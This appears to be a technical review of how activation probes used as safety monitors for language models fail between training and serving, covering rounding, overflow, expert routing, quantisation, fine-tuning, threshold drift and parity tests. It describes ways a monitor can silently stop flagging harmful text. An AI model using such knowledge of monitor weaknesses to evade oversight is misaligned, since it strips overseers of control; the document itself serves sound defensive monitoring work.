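Probes that read generated tokens were less stable. The table shows the share of verdicts that flipped between two runs, pooled over all settings. "Same tokens" means the two runs had the same token at each of the four positions that Khatri could compare.

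| Token that the probe reads | All texts | Same tokens | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

About a fifth of the comparisons are in the last column, but they account for about 96% of the flips at token 20. Where the tokens matched, the flip rate stayed near 0.15%. Some of these flips may also come from text that briefly differed between the recorded positions.

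The last column rises partly because it includes texts that hadn't diverged yet. Only a third of the texts in this group had diverged by token 5. If nearly all the flips by then came from those texts, the flip rate among them was already about 11%, not much below the rate at token 20.

When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference between two runs can change which one the model generates. That token becomes part of the input for the next step, so the runs process different text from then on. The next table shows how often this happened for different changes between runs. The float16 row covers only Llama and Qwen.

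| Difference between the two runs | First generated token differs | Token 20 differs | Verdicts flipped at the prompt | Verdicts flipped at token 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in float32 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Batch size, in float16 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.02% | 0.63% |
| Batch size, in bfloat16 | 2.1% | 25.1% | 0.14% | 3.63% |
| float32 or bfloat16 | 2.6% | 31.7% | 0.12% | 4.37% |

In float32, changing the batch size flipped none of 201,960 verdicts. The evidence is weaker than that total suggests, because the verdicts come from only 1,870 test texts, each counted for several models, probes, positions and pairs of batch sizes. For Llama and Qwen, the prompt activations were also identical across batch sizes, so a flip there was practically impossible. This is still good evidence that the flips in the other rows come from rounding, since the models, texts and probes were the same.

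Of the texts that diverged, 12.5% to 15.8% got a different verdict at token 20, and the rate was similar whether the runs differed in batch size or number format. Coarser rounding changes more verdicts mainly because it makes the text diverge more often.

The probes weren't clearly less accurate on diverged text either. Average accuracy on texts that diverged and texts that didn't differed by less than 0.25 percentage points at every position. However, accuracy on the texts that didn't diverge fell from 94.6% at the prompt to 87.7% at token 20, which suggests that more scores lie near the threshold at later tokens.

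In these tasks, the correct label depends only on the prompt. A film review's sentiment stays the same however the model continues the text, so when the verdict flips, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. But when a monitor checks answers for harmful content, the correct verdict depends on the answer, so the probe should give different verdicts if the model refuses a request in one run and complies in another. The monitor works as intended if it scored the answer the user received, but regenerating that answer later to investigate an alert could produce a different text and a different score.

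### Why the model's choice is more fragile than the probe's

The bfloat16 batch-size change flipped 0.14% of verdicts at the prompt, but it changed the model's choice of next token in 2.1% of cases, 15 times as often. Both decisions depend on the same slightly altered activations, so the difference must come from how close each decision was.

A model chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens, and two of the best candidates often have nearly the same probability. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run on the same question, "have" was slightly ahead, with 46.65% to 46.64% for "know".

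A model computes these probabilities from a score for each token, called a logit. The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, which was ln(49.75/43.91) ≈ 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the logits were in that range, rounding one of them by a single step would be enough to create or break the tie.

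A probe only compares one score with one threshold. Khatri's probes separated the two classes well, so most scores were too far from the threshold for rounding to change the decision. A probe for a harder task would have more scores near the threshold, so rounding should change its decisions more often.

### When a number is too large for the format

Gemma's failure in float16, described earlier, is an overflow. An overflow can make every score invalid, whereas rounding changes a few verdicts near the threshold. Khatri cites user reports that trace the overflow to how the model scales its starting vectors, combined with large weights in its normalisation steps. Bfloat16 avoids the overflow because it has a larger range, though it rounds more coarsely.

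This failure would be hard to miss in a product, because the logits were also all NaN, so the model couldn't generate a meaningful answer. A more dangerous failure could occur if the serving engine runs the model in bfloat16 but converts the activations to float16 before passing them to the probe. The model would work normally, but a component of 70,000 would become infinity in the probe's copy. If the probe's weight for that component is negative, the score would be minus infinity and the probe would never flag the text. If two infinite components push the score in opposite directions, the score would be NaN.

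Khatri recommends detecting and rejecting invalid activation values. A serving team can check for them before computing the score, but it also has to decide how to handle the affected requests.

### Larger batches and more GPUs

Khatri cites an earlier study he wrote with Dun Li Chan, *Do all LLMs know when they're being harmful?* (2026), which also reported that batch size had little effect on prompt activations. The agreement is reassuring, but the two studies share an author.

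Khatri's batch sizes of 4 to 16 are small for a busy service. The noise didn't increase between 4 and 16, so a batch of 200 wouldn't necessarily be noisier, but it could use routines he didn't test. He also used the same software throughout. If a probe were trained with Hugging Face's library and served in vLLM, different routines would compute its input activations even if the batch size and number format matched.

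He also did not split a model across several GPUs. With tensor parallelism, each GPU computes a partial sum, so changing the number of GPUs changes how the additions are grouped. Yuan and colleagues varied the number of GPUs when they tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used greedy decoding under 12 settings, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32.

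On a maths competition, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 settings in bfloat16, and zero in float32. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is less than three problems. In bfloat16, the length of the model's answers varied by about 9,200 tokens, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long reasoning before answering.

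A probe applied to the end of such an answer would often read completely different text in two runs. But Yuan and colleagues didn't test probes, and their pooled results don't separate the effect of GPU count from that of GPU type or batch size.

### Strict thresholds

Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive than his, because they have harder tasks and need low false-positive rates. The earlier example can illustrate why. Its scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean was 0 for benign inputs and 4 for harmful ones. Suppose the scores of two runs differ by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02.

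| Threshold | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | Harmful inputs with different verdicts in the two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 0.09% |
| 2.326 | 1% | 95.3% | 0.16% |
| 3.29 | 0.05% | 76.1% | 0.49% |

Rounding flips nearly six times as many verdicts on harmful inputs at the strictest threshold as at a threshold of 2, because the strictest threshold is much closer to the typical harmful score. Still, rounding would be a minor problem for this probe compared with the 24% of harmful inputs that it misses anyway.

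The only direct measurement comes from Khatri's study, where the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate changed by at most 0.34 points. He discusses this result together with measures that don't depend on a fixed threshold, so he probably chose a new threshold for each run. A deployed probe keeps its old threshold, so its false-positive rate can change too. The test sets are also small for measuring false-positive rates. About half of the 1,066 film-review sentences are negative, so a 1% false-positive rate corresponds to about five sentences, and a rate such as 0.05% can't be measured.

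### Mixture-of-experts models

All three of Khatri's models are dense, meaning that every token passes through the same weights. Many large models instead use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores.

This is another choice that rounding can change. In an example from *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on software for training language models, the serving engine selects experts 2 and 7 for a token, while the training code selects experts 2 and 8 with the same weights. Suppose the second expert's output counts for 40% of the layer's update. The update then changes by

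0.4 × (output of expert 8 − output of expert 7)

The size of this change depends on how different the two experts' outputs are, not on the size of the rounding difference that caused it, so a tiny error before the router can become a large one after it. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) warns that this can amplify rounding errors enough to change the model's output significantly.

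There is indirect evidence that the effect matters in practice. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) says that reinforcement learning became much more stable when the training code used the same experts that the serving engine had chosen. But small errors can accumulate over thousands of training steps, which doesn't happen with a frozen probe.

*Variational Routing* (2026) measured the router directly by adding noise to the inputs of each expert layer in Granite-MoE-3B, a small IBM model. The choice of experts became much less stable at a noise level of 0.005, which the paper calls "minute". But that number seems to apply to each dimension separately, like the noise level in Sahoo and colleagues' experiment. The model has more than 1,000 dimensions, so the whole noise vector would be more than 15% as long as the input. That is over ten times the 1% differences Khatri found, so the experiment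 doesn't show that ordinary rounding would have the same effect.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared the outputs of dense and mixture-of-experts models in different batches, repeating each test five times. Qwen3-8B, a dense model, always produced the same text. Qwen3-14B, also dense, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, each produced two different texts. Another mixture-of-experts model, gpt-oss-20b, produced 3.8 different texts on average. These results are consistent with batching having a larger effect on mixture-of-experts models, but they don't establish it, because the models also differed in size, prompt and software, and nobody recorded which experts the models used.

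A change of experts may also do less harm than the formula implies. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) found that dividing a model into more, smaller experts made the routing much less reproducible between training runs but didn't make the runs' outputs differ more. Perhaps each small expert contributes so little that replacing one hardly changes the output. No one seems to have published probe flip rates for a mixture-of-experts model, so a developer who serves one would have to measure how often the probe's verdicts change.

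## What happens when the served weights are not those the probe was trained on?

After a model's weights change, a frozen probe can rank inputs almost as well as before and still flag 15 times as many harmless ones at the same threshold. Compressing the weights usually has little effect on the ranking, while fine-tuning often makes it worse, but neither finding is enough to predict how the probe will perform at a fixed threshold. The main evidence comes from preprints published between June and November 2026, which tested updates of open models with at most 9 billion parameters.

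### Ways to change the weights

Quantisation typically rounds a model's weights from 16 bits to 8 or 4. Some schemes, such as W8A8, also round the activations.

LoRA fine-tunes a model without changing its original weight matrices. For a matrix W, training produces two thin matrices A and B, together called an adapter, and the layer computes Wx + B(Ax) instead of Wx. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, A and B contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. A developer can apply the adapter separately at run time or merge it by replacing W with W + BA. Both methods give the same result apart from rounding. QLoRA trains an adapter on top of a quantised model.

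### What fine-tuning and quantisation do to the ranking

In June 2026, Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested them, unchanged, on updated versions of the same models. The probes served as four monitors, which looked for harmful prompts, personal information, high-stakes situations, and unsafe requests among safe ones that sound unsafe. The twelve updates were five kinds of quantisation, three LoRA adapters, the same three adapters merged, and one QLoRA adapter. For each monitor, Duan trained probes at six layers, using five random subsets of the data at each layer. Three quantised versions of Gemma weren't publicly available, which left 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and subset.

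| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised to INT8 (8-bit) or NF4 (4-bit) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantised with GPTQ or AWQ (weights only) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantised with W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, applied at run time | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
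| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Across all the quantised models, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cells. The cells come from only 21 updated models, so the study is smaller than the number of cells makes it look, but the gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is wide and appears in both models.

Fine-tuning hurts the probe, but merging the adapter made almost no difference. Out of 720 matched pairs, only three had a drop of at least 0.05 in one version but not in the other. A serving team can therefore merge the adapter or keep it separate without worrying much about the probe's ranking.

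QLoRA looks worst, and Duan concludes that quantisation becomes riskier when combined with fine-tuning. However, the only QLoRA adapter in the study used safety data, while the LoRA figures average over a safety adapter and two others. Bakker and Louizos made a fairer comparison in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (October 2026) by training both kinds of adapter on the same examples of refusals. Their ordinary probes lost 4.8 to 9.8 points of AUROC (a point is 0.01) after QLoRA and 5.1 to 9.7 after LoRA, so QLoRA wasn't clearly worse.

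The damage also depends on what a probe detects. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of Duan's cells for detecting personal information, 36% for harmful prompts, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for telling unsafe requests from safe ones. Duan takes the last figure as evidence that retraining a behaviour does not necessarily damage the probe that monitors it. Bakker and Louizos found larger losses on the same prompt collection, XSTest. Their average losses after refusal training reached or came close to 5 points in every setting, whereas at most 12% of Duan's fine-tuned cells for this monitor could have lost that much. Neither paper explains the difference.

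The information that a probe needs usually survives fine-tuning. Duan trained new probes on the updated model's activations in 42 cells, and the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The updated model still separates the two classes, but along directions that the old probe's weights don't match well.

Most of these results are for probes that read the last token of a prompt. In a check on 12 cells, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082 AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompt. The sample is small, but it suggests that the main figures may understate the loss for monitors that read a model's responses.

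Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before anyone tests the updated model, such as the kind of update, the layer and the probe's original AUROC. For a family of updates the predictor had never seen, its ranking of the expected losses correlated at 0.72 with the true ranking, compared with 0.58 for a simple table of past averages. For a model it had never seen, the advantage nearly vanished (0.67 against 0.64), which isn't surprising with only two models to learn from. Duan recommends using the predictions to decide which probes to test first, not to replace testing.

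### Same ranking, different false-positive rate

Shire and Kim (November 2026) trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then replaced the model with a later public version without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates, two of them also on a second dataset, for a total of 18 combinations of update and dataset.

The first phase tested nine model updates. Most replaced a base model with its chat version, and both versions received plain text. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine. The second phase tested nine updates between chat models or between stages of post-training, mostly with chat templates. The rate at least doubled in two of these and fell by at least half in one.

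The table shows five of the 18 cells. Each ratio is an average over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts.

| Update | New false-positive rate ÷ old | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
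| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| OLMo-2-7B, supervised to preference-trained | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

The Mistral update in the first row caused the rise from 1.01% to 15.12% mentioned earlier. AUROC changed by 0.0058 in that cell and by no more than that in any other. A probe at a slightly later layer of the same model went from flagging 5.3% of XSTest's safe prompts, which only sound harmful, to flagging 48%.

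The fourth row is more worrying. The probe's false-positive rate fell to around a twentieth of what it had been, and the probe caught only half as many harmful prompts. The prompt format didn't change in this update, so a format change can't be the cause. But this is the only one of the 18 cells where the false-positive rate fell so far, so we can't tell from this study how often updates make a probe miss more harmful prompts.

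The contrast between the two phases is hard to interpret because they differ in the kind of update, the prompt format and some of the data. In two of the three affected cells of the second phase, the format changed along with the weights. The counts are also a little uncertain, because in four of the ten cells where the average rate at least doubled, the range across random splits included ratios below 2. Hardware explains almost none of the change. When Shire and Kim ran one Mistral model on two types of GPU, the false-positive rate changed by at most 0.3% of its value.

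Their fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B used LoRA adapters. After 25 training steps on a safety dataset, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on a general instruction dataset. Both rates were lower after 100 steps, at 10 and 1.4 times the target, although each figure comes from a single training run. A team therefore can't assume that a very short fine-tune will leave its probe reliable.

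All 18 probes in the main study still passed Duan's criteria, since none had lost 0.05 of AUROC or dropped below 0.70. The median AUROC loss after LoRA was about 0.009, compared with Duan's 0.037. Shire and Kim don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that they averaged activations over tokens and reported the best layer, while Duan read the last token and counted all six layers, including an early one.

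### Estimating the false-positive rate without labels

Shire and Kim found that two numbers describe most of the change: the mean and the standard deviation of the benign scores. Let these be μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. Their two-moment model takes each old score f and predicts the new one as

f_new = μ₁ + (f − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

The predicted false-positive rate is the share of these values at or above the threshold. The predicted change in this rate was usually within a factor of 1.5 of the true change. Predictions were less accurate when the rate moved noticeably, with 17 of those 22 registered cells falling within that factor. A version that used only the mean was that close in nine of the 22.

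The two-moment model uses scores from the same prompts whose false-positive rate it explains, so it isn't a forecast. For a check that a developer can run after an update, Shire and Kim use a separate set of benign prompts, the stored ones that originally set the threshold T. They assume that the scores follow a normal distribution and compute

G = P(Z > (T − μ₁)/σ₁) / P(Z > (T − μ₀)/σ₀)

where Z is a standard normal variable. G estimates how many times higher the false-positive rate is than before. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

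Suppose the stored prompts' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before an update, and a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2 after it. The threshold stays at 2.326, so it goes from 2.326 standard deviations above the mean to (2.326 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.52. If the scores are normally distributed, the share above the threshold rises from 1% to 6.4%, so G is 6.4 and the check raises an alarm.

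Shire and Kim compared several checks on the 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer in their first phase. They counted a combination as damaged if the false-positive rate at least doubled or at least halved.

| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations passed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate G | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting stored benign prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
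| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| AUROC rule based on Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |

Simple counting worked about as well as the formula and requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, which makes it the easier choice for most teams. But at a target of 1%, only about ten of 1,000 stored prompts should score above the threshold, and chance alone shifts that count by about three in either direction, whereas the formula uses all 1,000 scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds slightly more of the damage but flags almost half of the harmless changes, because it is sensitive to differences anywhere in the distribution.

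All three checks on benign prompts miss an update that lowers only the scores of harmful inputs, because the benign scores stay the same. To detect such an update, a developer has to keep some labelled harmful prompts and score them again.

### Moving the threshold or the activations

The easiest repair is to choose the threshold again. The developer runs the stored benign prompts through the updated model, sorts their scores and picks the value that flags 1% of them. This takes one pass over about 1,000 prompts and needs no new labels. In the nine cells of Shire and Kim's first phase, it brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. It also worked for probes that use a small neural network instead of a linear classifier.

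Choosing a new threshold doesn't always restore the old true-positive rate. For the Mistral update with the largest rise, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after it with a new threshold. The 79.1% in the earlier table therefore came from flagging far more prompts of every kind, not from a better probe. In most other cells, the probe with a new threshold caught about as many harmful prompts as before the update, or more.

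The stored prompts must resemble the benign requests for which the developer chose the original threshold. Shire and Kim tested two ways of using recent live traffic instead of stored prompts.

One way to reset the probe's threshold after a model update is to keep the flagged share of traffic constant. This works if the share of harmful requests stays the same. If that share rises around the time of the update, the extra harmful requests push the threshold up. On one dataset, when the share rose from 1% to 5%, the probe caught only 21% to 23% of harmful requests, compared with 37% to 42% before the update.

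The other option is to recompute the means and standard deviations used to standardise the activations. Recomputing them on the original training prompts, half of which were harmful, brought the false-positive rate to between 1.0 and 1.7 times its target. Recomputing them on traffic that was 99% benign gave a rate 5 to 24 times the target. This is probably because the zero point in training lay halfway between benign and harmful prompts, and standardising on traffic moves it to the middle of the benign prompts, which raises their scores.

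Duan proposes a different repair, label-free realignment, which changes the probe's input activations. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that maps each new activation x approximately back to the old one. The probe then scores Ax instead of x, with its weights unchanged. Of the 216 cells tested, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. For personal information, AUROC returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Matrices fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse, so simply adding a matrix doesn't explain the improvement.

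Duan reports that none of the 111 cells needed its scores recalibrated. This finding is not very informative, because Duan judged success by AUROC, which recalibration usually leaves unchanged.

Shire and Kim then tested realignment at a fixed threshold. Duan doesn't state how to fit the matrix, so they tried two methods, a regression and a pure rotation, on 27 updated probes each. The false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 probes with the regression and in 13 with the rotation. Regression tends to pull its predictions towards the average, which could distort the spread of the scores, but their tests of that explanation gave mixed results.

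Realignment restores a ranking that fine-tuning has damaged, and a new threshold restores the false-positive rate, so a developer who realigns a probe should also choose a new threshold. Realignment also needs more preparation, because someone must have kept either the old model or its activations on the paired prompts.

### Probes that measure angles

Bakker and Louizos tried to build a probe that an update damages less in the first place. They choose a fixed set of example texts, called anchors, and describe each input by how far its activation points away from the activation of each anchor. For an activation u and an anchor activation v, the distance is the angle between them:

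s(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

With 300 anchors, every input becomes a list of 300 angles, and the probe classifies the input from that list. The angles don't depend on an activation's length, so a 5% increase in length, which could triple an ordinary linear probe's score in an earlier example, doesn't affect an anchored probe.

For each input, the "global" version joins the activations from several layers into one vector before measuring the angles. The "local" version uses one layer. Bakker and Louizos trained both on XSTest, along with standard probes, and then quantised or fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in points. The ranges for refusal training cover LoRA and QLoRA with 256 or 512 examples.

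| Model and update | Standard probe | Local anchored | Global anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, INT8 | −2.3 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| 3B, NF4 | −3.6 | −2.6 | −0.3 |
| 7B, INT8 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 7B, NF4 | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| 3B, refusal training | −8.0 to −9.8 | −4.0 to −7.4 | −3.3 to −4.2 |
| 7B, refusal training | −4.8 to −8.1 | −6.5 to −13.0 | −0.1 to −1.2 |

The global probes held up much better than the standard ones, but it isn't clear that the anchors are the reason. Local anchored probes did worse than standard probes on the fine-tuned 7B model, so much of the benefit may come from reading six layers at once. The comparison doesn't include a standard probe on the same six layers, which would have tested this.

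The method also adds serving overhead because the engine has to return activations from six layers instead of one, and each hook is another place where the pipelines can differ. Bakker and Louizos also don't report what happens to a fixed threshold after an update, so a global anchored probe with a stable AUROC could still flag far too many prompts.

### Is quantisation harmless at a fixed threshold?

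The claim that quantisation is harmless to probes rests mainly on AUROC. In Duan's study, the median drop in AUROC for each of the three groups of quantised models was between 0.002 and 0.006. The Mistral update that raised the false-positive rate to 15% also lowered AUROC by only 0.006, so a drop this small does not rule out harm.

Duan recorded the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, but reports it for each monitor across all updates together, so the effect of quantisation isn't visible. That measure also assumes a newly chosen threshold. The test sets had at most about 150 benign examples, so a 1% false-positive rate amounts to one or two examples. Shire and Kim measured a frozen threshold but tested no quantised models. The closest case they mention is an anonymous submission on pruning, which removes weights instead of rounding them. By their account, a frozen probe flagged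 fewer inputs at a fixed threshold after pruning, and re-centring the activations restored most of the lost true-positive rate.

There is reason to expect quantisation to cause some systematic shift in probe scores. If rounding changes a weight matrix from W to W + E, the layer's output for an input x changes by Ex. The error matrix E is the same for every request, unlike the errors from changing batch sizes. The average change over many inputs is E times the average input, which is generally not zero, so all scores can move in the same direction.

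How far the scores move depends on how closely this common shift aligns with the probe's weights. Suppose a probe has a vector of 4,096 weights with length 1, benign scores with a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold that flags 1% of them. If quantisation adds the same vector of length 5 to every activation, in a random direction, the scores typically move by 5/√4,096 ≈ 0.08. An upward move of that size raises the false-positive rate to only 1.2%. If the cosine between the added vector and the weights is 0.2, the scores rise by 1 and the false-positive rate rises to 9.2%. The smaller change seems more likely because there is no obvious reason for rounding to favour the probe's direction, but this conclusion rests on argument rather than measurement.

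Varshney provides some indirect evidence by simulating weight quantisation in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and comparing the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts before and after. The quantised model's direction had a cosine of 0.9999 with the original at 8 bits and 0.965 at 4 bits. Two estimates from different prompts within the same 4-bit model had a cosine of 0.980 with each other, so the 4-bit direction had rotated by more than estimation noise could explain.

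Varshney also measured how strongly activations pointed along the original direction. The average rose by 0.7% at 8 bits and fell by 6.7% at 4 bits. For a probe with w·x = 40 and b = −39, these changes would move the score from 1 to 1.3 or to −1.7. With a threshold of 0, the probe would still flag this input in the 8-bit model but miss it in the 4-bit one. This example is sensitive because two large numbers nearly cancel. Real probes may be less sensitive, and Varshney didn't test a trained probe this way.

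Eight-bit quantization isn't always safe either. On Qwen2.5-3B, Bakker and Louizos found that INT8 lowered the AUROC of standard probes by 2.3 points on average, mostly because of one of the six layers. If the other five hardly changed, that layer lost about 14 points. A developer who had chosen that layer would have a badly damaged probe, even though the average loss for the model looks tolerable.

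The effect also depends on which numbers the engine rounds. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) added 8-bit activations to models that already had 8-bit weights. The top result changed for 6% or 7% of inputs in classification and for 52% or 53% in retrieval, where a model picks the best match from a collection. Each set of activations shared one fixed scale, and finer scaling would probably do less harm. A probe's decision is more like classification than retrieval. Even so, a few percent of changed verdicts would be far more than the 0.14% that Khatri found at the last prompt token after changing the batch size in bfloat16. Duan doesn't report how many verdicts changed in the quantised models.

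Serving engines can also quantise the keys and values in the KV cache. The weights stay the same, but each new token attends to rounded keys and values from earlier tokens, so its residual stream changes too. Research code that processes a whole text in one pass normally doesn't round them.

Studies of quantised caches have measured model behaviour rather than probe performance. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that 8-bit caches largely preserve a model's refusals of harmful requests, while 4-bit caches cause them to break down. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, tested low-bit caches in eleven models. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals although its perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. Monitoring perplexity alone would have missed this loss. These results don't show whether a probe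 would still have flagged the same prompts, because a model can recognise a request as harmful and answer it anyway.

The evidence on FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, conflicts. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) found that an FP8 cache changed no task score by more than the variation between random seeds. But only 16 of that model's 64 layers keep such a cache, so FP8 rounding affects a smaller share of its layers than in most models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a divergence of 7.61 between the token probabilities with and without an FP8 cache, compared with a limit of 0.05 for its training method. The paper attributes this to rounding errors that build up over a long context. A divergence that large would ruin most answers, so a faulty setting, such as a badly chosen scale, seems at least as likely a cause.

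A developer can measure the false-positive rate for a particular model by scoring the stored benign prompts in the serving engine, with the production settings for weights, activations and cache. Some of those prompts should be as long as real conversations, because short ones use few rounded cache entries.

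## How can a mismatch be found?

The most direct method is a parity test. It sends the same stored prompts through the training code and the serving engine, then compares the results stage by stage. Each stage depends on the ones before it, so the first comparison that fails shows roughly where the fault is.

### Six comparisons in order

1. Both pipelines process the same token numbers.
2. Both return the same number of activations, at the same token positions.
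3. The activations at each layer agree in relative distance and cosine.
4. The probe's scores agree.
5. The verdicts agree.
6. The false-positive rate at the deployed threshold is the same.

The first two must match exactly, while the other four need a tolerance.

The first test should compare the tokens the engine processed, not the text the application sent, because the engine may apply its own template. If the probe reads the model's answers, the training code should process the tokens the served model generated. If the training code generates its own answer, rounding can change the text, which is enough to make the later comparisons fail.

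The count has to come before lining up the activations. AWS's *Tensor Compare Design* describes a tool that compares a model in Hugging Face's library with the same model in vLLM on Amazon's chips. The tool matches generation steps by token position and drops reference steps that have no counterpart. If the engine returned activations for only half of the generated tokens, the tool would compare that half and would not report the rest as missing.

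The third test uses two measures because they respond to different faults. Relative distance is the length of the difference between two activations divided by the length of the first. Cosine measures only how closely their directions match. In the earlier example, the full stream was (2, 2, 1) and the MLP output alone was (−1, 2, 0), which gives a relative distance of 1.05 and a cosine of 0.30. The normalised stream is at a relative distance of 0.42 from the full stream but has a cosine of exactly 1, so a test that used only cosine would miss the mismatch.

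When a layer fails, a few further comparisons can narrow down the cause:

- If the served vector is closest to the training vector from the next layer, the hook is probably off by one.
- With tensor parallelism, the residual stream should be identical on every GPU after the all-reduce. *vLLM-Lens* relies on this and captures it on only one. If the GPUs disagree, the hook is probably reading partial sums.
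- If two vectors contain the same numbers in a different order, the hardware may have rearranged them. According to AWS, this happens to one model on its trn3 chips, where the developer has to restore the order before comparing.

Looking at the average score difference separately from the spread can reveal a small systematic shift along the probe's weights that passed the distance test. If rounding adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each score, the average of that noise over 1,000 prompts is typically only about 0.0006. A constant shift of 0.005 would therefore be clear in the average, although it couldn't be detected from any single prompt.

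Comparing activations and scores across the two pipelines can also separate faults before the hook from faults after it. For a linear probe that reads one token, an activation difference δ can change the score by at most ‖w‖ ‖δ‖, where w includes any standardisation. If the scores differ by more than that, the code that computes the score must contain an error, such as a missing standardisation step.

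For verdicts, the flip rate can look harmless when a probe rarely flags anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e that two unrelated sets of verdicts would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Suppose each pipeline flags 1% of prompts and their verdicts differ on 1% of prompts. Then p_o is 0.99, p_e is 0.01² + 0.99² = 0.9802, and κ is only 0.49. Each pipeline flags only half of the prompts that the other flags. In Khatri's study, where far more verdicts were positive, κ was 0.999 at the last prompt token and 0.941 at the 20th generated token.

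The false-positive rate comes last because it is the least useful for locating a fault and because, as the next calculations show, it takes the most prompts to measure.

### How large a difference is normal?

A tolerance of zero would reject correct pipelines. A developer can instead base the tolerance on the difference between two runs known to be correct, such as runs of the same model with two batch sizes. This means computing the relative distance between them for each prompt and layer, and setting the tolerance somewhat above the largest values. Each layer needs its own tolerance because noise can grow with depth. In Khatri's data, deeper layers were typically 1.6 times as noisy as an early one, but 6.4 times as noisy in one case.

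The right tolerance also depends on the number format. For Gemma-3-4B, changing the batch size moved prompt activations by a median of 0.49% in bfloat16 and 0.00005% in float32, a roughly 10,000-fold difference. A tolerance of 0.0001% would suit float32 but reject practically every correct bfloat16 run. A tolerance loose enough for bfloat16, such as 2%, would miss float32 errors thousands of times larger than rounding error.

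*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) sets tolerances this way for a related problem, checking that a company runs the model it claims to run. The method records the 128 largest components of the last layer's activation at every 32nd generated token. A checker then processes the same text in a single pass and compares the values. Across different GPUs, attention routines and degrees of tensor parallelism, at most 28 of the 128 values had mismatched exponents when both runs were correct. Adding a hidden system prompt caused at least 67 mismatches. The paper sets the limit for bfloat16 at 38.

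The checker allowed only eight mismatches for float32. When the exponents matched, it allowed an average mantissa difference of 10 steps in bfloat16 and 256 in float32. A bfloat16 step is 65,536 times as large as a float32 step, so the float32 tolerance is about 2,560 times stricter. Every bfloat16 run failed when the checker used float32 and its stricter limits.

AWS avoids choosing a fixed tolerance by adding a third run in float32. For each part of the model, its tool computes

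ratio = error of the served run / error of the reference bfloat16 run

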